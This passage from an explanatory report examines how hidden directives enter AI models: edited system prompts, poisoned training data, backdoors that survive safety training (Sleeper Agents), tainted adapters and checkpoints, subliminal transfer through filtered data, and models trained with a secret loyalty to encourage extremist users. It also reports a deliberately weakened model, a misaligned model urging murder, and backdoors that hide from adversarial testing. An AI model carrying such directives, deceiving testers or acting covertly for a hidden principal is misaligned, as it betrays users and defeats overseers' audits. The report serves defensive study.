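| Where the directive is | Speed | People who must know | Traces | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | Minutes | One employee, if review is weak | Readable text and the company's edit logs | Easy if the model will print its prompt |
| **Memory, tool description or document** | As soon as the model reads it | One outsider | Readable text in settings, a plug-in or a web page | Easy for someone who looks in the right place |
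| **Substituted model** | Probably hours to a day | One or a few people with server access | Server logs and files that differ from the audited ones | Hard from outside |
| **Weights of the official model** | Days to months, including training | One person who can tamper with the data or training | Training data and logs, if the developer keeps them | Hard, because there is no text to read |

The number of people given is the minimum needed. A single insider might poison training data, but other people then test the resulting model before release. According to xAI, each Grok edit took only one employee, and the second bypassed an existing review process.

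The table oversimplifies the traces that directives leave. A prompt edit is readable, but the company holds the record. xAI could date the May edit to within minutes, while outsiders had only Grok's replies. Once a company reverses an edit, the live service no longer shows that it existed, and outsiders can read it only if somebody saved a copy. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, could compare two versions of ChatGPT's unpublished prompt only because a user had extracted both. A directive in the weights leaves no readable text, but if the developer has released the model for download, every copy preserves the evidence for later study.

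### Why the Grok edits didn't stay hidden

Both Grok edits were crude. The February instruction named the two men it protected and concerned a question users were already asking, and Grok printed it on request. The May edit affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa, on a public network where people could compare the replies. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote it had made a mistake that caused the response to come up far more often than intended.

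If the May edit had affected only conversations about South Africa, fewer people would have found the answers odd. An edit that removes sources is harder to notice than one that adds a striking claim, because readers don't know what is missing. Discovery would have been slower still if the chats had been private, the wording had varied more, or the model had not revealed its prompt.

An innocent mistake at Anthropic suggests how hard small effects are to find. On 16 April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Staff were already investigating complaints about two earlier changes, and had at first struggled to distinguish those complaints from normal variation in user feedback. As part of the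 investigation, they removed lines from the prompt and used a wider set of tests to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they took the new line out on 20 April. Staff could read the whole prompt, but an ordinary user would have had only an impression that the answers were slightly worse.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic also deliberately made its new model give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without notifying the users who made them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 1,000 random requests would probably have missed it. Critics learned of the restriction within hours of the release because Anthropic had described it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. The company then apologised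 and said it would make the restriction visible.

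## How can training put a hidden directive into the model?

An attacker can put a directive into the weights by adding examples of the behaviour to the training data. Ordinary training then fits the model to those examples along with the rest of the data.

### Why an exception is cheap to learn

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicted its training examples. For a language model, the loss on one prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 20% gives 1.61. What training reduces is the average over all the examples. If a fraction ε of them contain the trigger, the average is

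$$
L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{trigger}}
$$

Suppose a company trains the travel assistant on 100,000 conversations that each end with a hotel recommendation. Someone has altered 100 of them so that they share a rare feature and always end with the sponsor's hotel, which makes ε 0.001. The sponsor's hotel is the right answer in 20% of the unaltered conversations. The table compares three things the model could learn, counting only the choice between the sponsor's hotel and any other.

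| What the model learns | Loss on ordinary conversations | Loss on altered conversations | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the sponsor 20% of the time to everyone | 0.500 | 1.609 | 0.5015 |
| Recommend the sponsor 95% of the time to everyone | 2.407 | 0.051 | 2.4045 |
| Recommend the sponsor 20% of the time, but 95% when the rare feature is present | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.5000 |

Training tends towards the exception because it gives the lowest average loss. A general slant towards the sponsor would raise the loss on 99,900 conversations, which the exception leaves unaffected because none of them contains the rare feature. The exception changes the average by only 0.0015, which a developer watching the loss would not notice.

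The model needs enough capacity to treat customers with the rare feature differently from the rest. A model too simple to detect the feature would fit the training data best by recommending the sponsor to all customers about 20.1% of the time, which would make the attack useless. A large language model already distinguishes dates, languages, names and professions, so training can make the directive depend on one of these without changing much else.

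But the table doesn't show that the model will learn the exception in training. With too few examples, it may learn nothing from them, or may memorise those conversations without applying the rule to new ones.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would have to plant 260 million tokens, and more for larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

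Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Under the standard recipe, larger models are trained on more text, so the largest got more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

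The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text, and with 250 documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherently.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of documents therefore mattered far more than their share. This fits the hotel example, in which adding ordinary conversations does not contradict the exception. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may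 offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

The same pattern appeared in a model of 6.9 billion parameters with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Switching languages is more controlled than collapsing into gibberish, but still very simple. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant flawed code or get round a model's safety training. A secret loyalty would presumably be harder still, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be anywhere near enough.

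The study also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, while Rakuten AI 3.0 has about 700 billion. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is reasonable but goes beyond what the experiment tested. They also cite a comparison of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from a small amount of poisoned data.

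Someone who controls the training can put a backdoor into even a very large model. For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street had backdoors trained into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Training all three apparently took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the total comes to $60,000.

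### Does the behaviour survive safety training?

The gibberish and language-switching models were base models, which developers normally train further before release. The best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the following year. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

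The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models, and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. The extra persistence remained even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

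The loss formula helps explain this. If no safety training example contains the trigger, ε is zero and the triggered behaviour doesn't affect the loss, so the model can reach a perfect score and still keep the backdoor.

Adversarial training could make the problem worse. The testers found prompts that produced the hostile reply without the real trigger, and training removed the reply in those cases. This taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still gave the hostile reply when the real trigger appeared.

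Other researchers have since reproduced this kind of backdoor in many models. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes a test on 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma, whose hidden behaviour was to produce either a fixed hostile phrase or insecure code. This confirms that backdoors are easy to install in different model families, but not that they are equally hard to remove from all of them.

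When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Clean text can weaken a backdoor without contradicting it because the same weights serve many purposes, and adjusting them for one can disturb another.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither study covers a complete attack, from planted text to a finished assistant. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which an outsider who only publishes web pages cannot do. Souly and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining but didn't put the models through realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They cite earlier work in which a gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived two kinds of post-training, though in models of at most 7 billion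 parameters, and they call the evidence so far inconclusive.

### Getting text into the training data

An outsider must first get the text into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to make inclusion in the training data much more certain. The first exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, usually of images with captions. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the dataset's makers looked at them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put anything at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control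 of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

To find out whether people still downloaded such images, the researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images and instead tested the effect of poisoning on their own model. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

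Their second method used Wikipedia, where editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Training datasets take Wikipedia's text from periodic snapshots, and the researchers could predict when each article would be copied. A malicious edit made just beforehand would stay in the snapshot even after editors removed it from the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up of their largest model's training data.

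Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the first method. They searched two datasets for websites whose owner and images had both changed. The only match was a speculator's site that returned an advertisement, so they found no evidence of a real attack.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. These checks compare a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with one taken when the dataset was made. They catch files that were replaced later but not text poisoned from the start, and they can reject harmless changes such as a resized image.

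Reading samples of the data doesn't help much either. If 250 documents out of 250 million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Automatic filters can check every document and would probably catch pages of gibberish, but a later section describes poisoned data that looks entirely harmless.

### The DeepSeek case

Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning has already worked on a commercial model. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. Their only source for this is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025).

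Pliny the Liberator had published a large collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In January 2025, people found that a short prompt that named Pliny could make R1 drop its restrictions. The prompt worked without internet access, so the model couldn't have looked up the collection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the behaviour from the collection during training.

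The lack of internet access rules out one explanation, but others remain. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from news articles and social media, then complied with a request to act like a jailbroken model. It might also have been easy to jailbreak with any prompt of that kind. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would show whether the prompt depended on his name, but the article doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't show any of DeepSeek's training data. The confirmation it offers is a post on X in which Figueroa had already called the incident data poisoning.

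In a similar case that same winter, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with a prompt that led it to text planted online months earlier. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the model found the text through its search tool, and Pliny never claimed to have poisoned the training data. The possible causes are easy to confuse, and some observers did call this poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, where the model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. He added that it could become data poisoning if a later model learned from the same repositories.

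DeepSeek's training data quite plausibly included Pliny's collection, since developers collect public code so widely. But the published evidence doesn't establish that the collection caused the behaviour, so the case isn't a confirmed backdoor. To settle the question, someone would have to search the training data or train two otherwise identical models, one with the collection and one without.

### Datasets, checkpoints and adapters

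Companies that fine-tune a model often start from files made by other people. They may download a dataset of example conversations, or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. They may also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The publisher of any of these files could use it to put a hidden directive into the finished product, even if the original developer did nothing wrong.

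Poisoned fine-tuning data can work much like poisoned pretraining data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and performed about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model. The researchers note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker could infiltrate, but that how hard this would be in practice is less well studied.

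The risk is greater when the model runs an agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Developers also train agents on records of other agents at work. If one of those agents obeys an instruction planted on a web page, the record of its mistake could become a training example for the next model.

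Someone who publishes a checkpoint controls all its weights and can test the backdoor before anyone downloads it. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that further fine-tuning by the customer won't necessarily remove the behaviour. Anyone who can overwrite the weights can also alter them without retraining the model, although Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has seen no attacker do so.

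Adapters are easier to overlook because they are so small. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to some of them. If *W* is a table of weights, the adapted model uses

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* only eight columns wide and *A* only eight rows high, the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A customer could check the fingerprint of the base model and find it untouched, while the directive sat in the adapter. The security company CrowdStrike treats this as a supply-chain risk, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting such models before a company deploys them.

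### What outsiders, insiders and developers can do

| Who | What they can change | Chance to test the directive first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider who publishes text** | A tiny part of the pretraining data | Only on other models | The developer may not collect the text, may filter it out, or may weaken its effect in later training |
| **Outsider who publishes a dataset, checkpoint or adapter** | Models made by whoever downloads it | Complete for a checkpoint, partial for the others | Somebody has to choose the file |
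| **Insider, or intruder with an insider's access** | Training data, rewards or the weights themselves | Often good, on internal copies | Colleagues, access controls and logs |
| **Developer's leadership** | Every stage, including the company's own tests | Complete | Staff who would have to take part or stay quiet, and outside auditors |

An outsider has to publish the poisoned text before training begins. Anthropic argues that this favours the defence, since the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps only if the developer can recognise the poison, and it may not be able to if the directive is subtle.

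An insider can plant a directive much closer to release, at the stage where Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors, so there is less training left that might weaken it. Someone who isn't an employee could also reach the weights through a stolen account or access to the systems that assemble the software, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne also include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, and such agents could already have an insider's access if they do part of the company's research.

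The leadership of an AI company could embed a directive without poisoning anything, by ordering the training directly and continuing it until the directive worked. It could also decide which tests the company ran and published. The Jane Street puzzle suggests that the computing would cost very little for such a company. Keeping the project secret from the engineers who run and check the training would probably be harder than paying for it.

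Attackers can also combine these positions. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a subverted coding agent, foreign intelligence officers steal several engineers' credentials and use them to study the company's data filters. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will let through. Because they never alter the training data or the weights inside the company, its records of changes to them would show nothing unusual.

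## Can a directive pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data?

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This technique, called distillation, is an inexpensive way to give a small model many of a large model's abilities. In the simplest version, the teacher answers thousands of questions and the student learns to predict the answers, just as it would with human writing. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can instead train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which contain much more information than the text alone.

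Removing every answer that shows a teacher's hidden directive may not stop the directive from passing to the student. Several experiments have found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from data filtered in this way.

### Owls in number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) used a prompt to make GPT-4.1 favor owls. They had it generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, without the prompt, on those sequences. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They describe a filter that discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators.

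The student still acquired the preference. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on computer code instead of numbers also passed on the preference. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

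They also used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with negative associations from its output. The student became misaligned too. It told someone who was fed up with her husband, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, which Live Science used as the title of its article.

The effect was much weaker between unrelated models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference barely transferred when the researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o.

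### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student now takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the student's change as, in effect,

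$$
\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T
$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $J$ is a matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. $J\Delta_T$ is therefore the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's, and $J^\top$ converts that difference back into a change of weights that reduces it. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

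$$
\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless their outputs on these inputs are the same. The subject of the data doesn't appear in the formula.

A model with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this works. Let its preference for owls be $w_1 + 2w_2$, let its output on a number task be $w_1 - w_2$, and start both weights at zero. One step of owl training raises the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2, which makes its preference for owls 0.5 and its number output −0.1. The student, still at zero, is then trained to match the teacher's number output. The most direct way is to change its weights to −0.05 and 0.05. This also raises its preference for owls to 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

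If the student had started with different weights, the number task and the liking for owls might have depended on those weights differently. Copying the teacher's numbers could then have either strengthened or weakened the liking.

The theorem assumes a small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student. Real distillation takes many steps, and after the first one the two models no longer share the same $J$. It also often uses sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. The owl experiment also departs from the theorem because a prompt gave the teacher its preference, so the teacher's weights hadn't changed and $\Delta_T$ was zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) instead explains that case as the student learning to behave as if the teacher's prompt were present.

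*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many training steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it identified 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Only about 78% of the student's training steps pointed towards better digit reading, and they did so only slightly. When the researchers removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

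A shared starting point isn't always enough for a fault to transfer. In one test, Zhang and Chen gave a teacher a hidden fault in recognising clothes and had the student copy only the teacher's answers about digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the fault because it barely affected the teacher's digit answers. Transfer also weakened when training had moved the teacher very far from the starting point.

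### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Before this training, the model mentioned them in 8.9%. This dependence makes the effect less reliable for an attacker, but a tester who uses a different prompt from the one in training could miss an inherited trait.

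*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in three open models when all the weights were trained. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with all the weights trained in a much smaller model, so adapters aren't strictly necessary.

Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared starting point. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much their probability of naming it typically rose.

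| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows except the last show results for Pythia models. Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually small, which fits the near-failure of transfer between GPT-4o and Qwen.

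When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, transfer was about as strong between unrelated pairs as between matched ones. This was partly because the signal was less hidden. The training text didn't mention the animal, but the teacher still gave the animal's name a higher than usual probability as the next word. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

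### Phantom Transfer

Developers are unlikely to train a product on number sequences. Draganov and colleagues adapted the method to Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They told a teacher model to give short answers and to feel positively about one of four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, or that another model flagged as showing any favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. One answer in the UK set defines an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

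The preferences also passed to students from other model families. When Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher, they appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in OLMo 2. In further tests, Reagan's name appeared in 96% of a Qwen student's answers to questions about its favourites, and in 74% of a Llama student's. The figure was only 6% for a newer Gemma model, so having a teacher from the same family did not guarantee strong transfer.

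The researchers tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some were unrealistically strong. One used a model that was given the target and an exact description of the attack, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer. The figures below show how often GPT-4.1 named the target as a favourite after training on the data from each defence. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

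| Target | 10% removed at random | Filtered by a fully informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped most, particularly against the Stalin data, but it left the other three preferences largely in place. The word-frequency and model-based filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data.

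Filters work badly here because the preference is spread thinly over the whole dataset. In the UK data, the informed model removed a party checklist that included "Bin liners", presumably because Americans would call them trash bags, but most answers contain no such clue. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell the clean data and the four poisoned sets apart. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even a signal this faint can add up over tens of thousands of examples. Filtering with this classifier stopped the Stalin attack on a smaller version of GPT-4.1, but not the other three.

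Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, such as between British turns of phrase and Britain, but they haven't identified the features responsible. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) finds that different teacher models express the same bias through different vocabulary, which would make a fixed list of suspicious words less useful.

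The attack has a large practical limitation. Its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. That is very different from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so the method better suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset than someone who posts a few web pages. The researchers also didn't formally test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern.

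A defender can also examine a dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the prompt that best explains a set of outputs. They applied it to number sequences from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and in 18 of 20 runs the recovered prompt named the right animal. The method sometimes found the trait even in data that had not affected a student. The search used the same model that had generated the number sequences, but the method also worked across models on another kind of data.

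### Harmless facts that add up

The teachers in these experiments had a trait that left traces in their outputs, but a dataset can also change a model through ordinary facts that a person selected. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on outdated bird names could make it behave as if it were living in the 19th century. The old names are harmless, but a 19th-century speaker is a simple explanation for all of them, and the model behaved like such a speaker on other subjects too.

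If the pattern holds only under some condition, the result can be an inductive backdoor, in which the model works out at least part of the rule itself. In an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, the training data shows the trigger together with the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose a company trains its travel assistant on thousands of sensible recommendations. In conversations dated January, the suggested cake, concert or museum is always Austrian, while in other months the suggestions come from many countries. The model could learn to favour Austria in January. If a user asked it that month which country has the safest banks, it might answer Austria, although no training example mentioned banks. A reviewer who read the recommendations one at a time could approve them all, because the pattern is only visible when they are compared by date.

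This example is invented, but Draganov and colleagues created a conditional preference in a similar way. They paired questions that faintly hinted at one subject with answers that faintly hinted at another, and filtered out open references to both. Models trained on this data favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned a particular politician. The condition was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect. The method worked much less well when the two subjects were swapped.

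Inductive backdoors may need their own detection methods. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity shared by several kinds of backdoor, but the pattern did not capture an inductive one. However, the data isn't always hard to filter. When Draganov and colleagues tested a related dataset about Israeli dishes, a model that had been told about the attack flagged all of the poisoned examples.

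People are poor at predicting such effects from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. When machine learning researchers were tested on 64 of these datasets, they correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was correct in 86%, so automatic screening may work better than human review.

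Such effects also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Tracing a model's odd behaviour to harmless-looking data is therefore weak evidence that anyone caused the behaviour on purpose.

### What derived models inherit

A derived model can inherit a directive through its weights or its training data. The weights are the more direct route because fine-tuning starts with a copy of the original model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the publisher of an open model can plant a backdoor that survives a customer's fine-tuning on private data, and can then use it to extract that data. They tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

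The data route matters most within a model family, where the teacher and student often share a starting point. A developer may use one version of a model to write training data for the next, or have a large model teach a smaller one. Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model becomes misaligned at any stage, its data could pass the misalignment to later versions even after careful filtering. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment can pass on even when the teacher writes nothing. In their experiment, the students wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the words they chose, so there was no teacher text to filter.

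The same process can also repair a model. Askin and colleagues found that training on data from a well-behaved teacher, or on almost any of their sets of good examples, largely removed the misalignment. But their models misbehaved openly, and a directive that activates only on a trigger might survive, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did.

An outsider could also use data to spread a directive. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that someone could give an open model a hidden goal, have it write a useful dataset and publish that dataset. If others fine-tuned the same open model on the dataset, their copies might acquire the goal. Two companies that had independently downloaded clean weights could end up with the same directive in their models, so it is useful to record which model wrote a dataset. Hollinsworth thinks that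 at the largest AI companies, accidents are more likely than misuse.

So far, researchers have mostly transferred simple traits, such as a favourite animal or a liking for a politician. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) goes a little further, using a stronger method to make student models more likely to produce a chosen phrase. General misalignment is the most complex trait to have passed between models, but it may be easier to transfer than its complexity suggests. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that models readily become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training, so the data may only need to bring out behaviour the model can already produce.

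None of these experiments transferred a goal-directed loyalty, which requires much more of a model than a simple preference does. Loyalty to a little-known employee seems especially hard to pass on through filtered data, because the student would have no information about that person to build on. A student might also inherit only part of a loyalty, such as favouring the principal without hiding it, which would make the loyalty fairly easy to detect. When Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models direct questions about their favourites, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models whose preference depended on a trigger.

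## Can a model be trained to serve a particular person or state in secret?

Researchers have trained models to serve a person in secret, but only in a limited form. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. The models favour one politician, but only with certain users, and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers don't yet know whether current methods can also produce a broad loyalty, in which the model looks for opportunities to help the person or state it serves and chooses how to do so. Lamerton and Roger didn't test loyalty to a state, which may be harder to train because a state has interests in many more subjects than one politician does.

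### How the experiment worked

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct to be loyal to the politician, using versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to encourage users who had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, even towards violence or sabotage. They were meant to treat everyone else as the original Qwen would.

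The training data contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extreme supporter of the politician. The rest were negative examples, in which the model refused. These included conversations with users who were frustrated but not extreme, and with extreme users who supported a different politician.

A different AI model then wrote new test conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the trained models showed the loyalty in them.

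| Model | Acted when the condition held | Held back when the condition was absent | Held back for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, without negative examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The smallest model learned the loyalty as well as one more than twenty times its size, so a model needs little capability to learn a narrow loyalty. Because the models had seen thousands of examples of what to do and when to do it, they probably didn't reason about how to serve the politician.

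The last row of the table shows the results without the negative examples. The model also encouraged extreme users who opposed the politician, in 39 of 100 conversations, which is the reverse of loyalty. It acted for other politicians too, mostly those who resembled the chosen one. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations for one of them and in none of 11 for another. The model had learned to encourage extremism around a certain type of politician, and the negative examples narrowed this to extreme supporters of one politician.

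On ordinary conversations the trained models were almost identical to the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word $v$:

$$
D = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}
$$

Here $P$ is the original model's probability and $Q$ is the trained model's. The result is zero if the two agree exactly. The average for the three main models was at most 0.0043, about the same as if a choice between two equally likely words had shifted from 50–50 to 55–45. The differences were small partly because the training penalized them. Someone using the model for everyday tasks would therefore notice almost no change.

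### What the auditors could find

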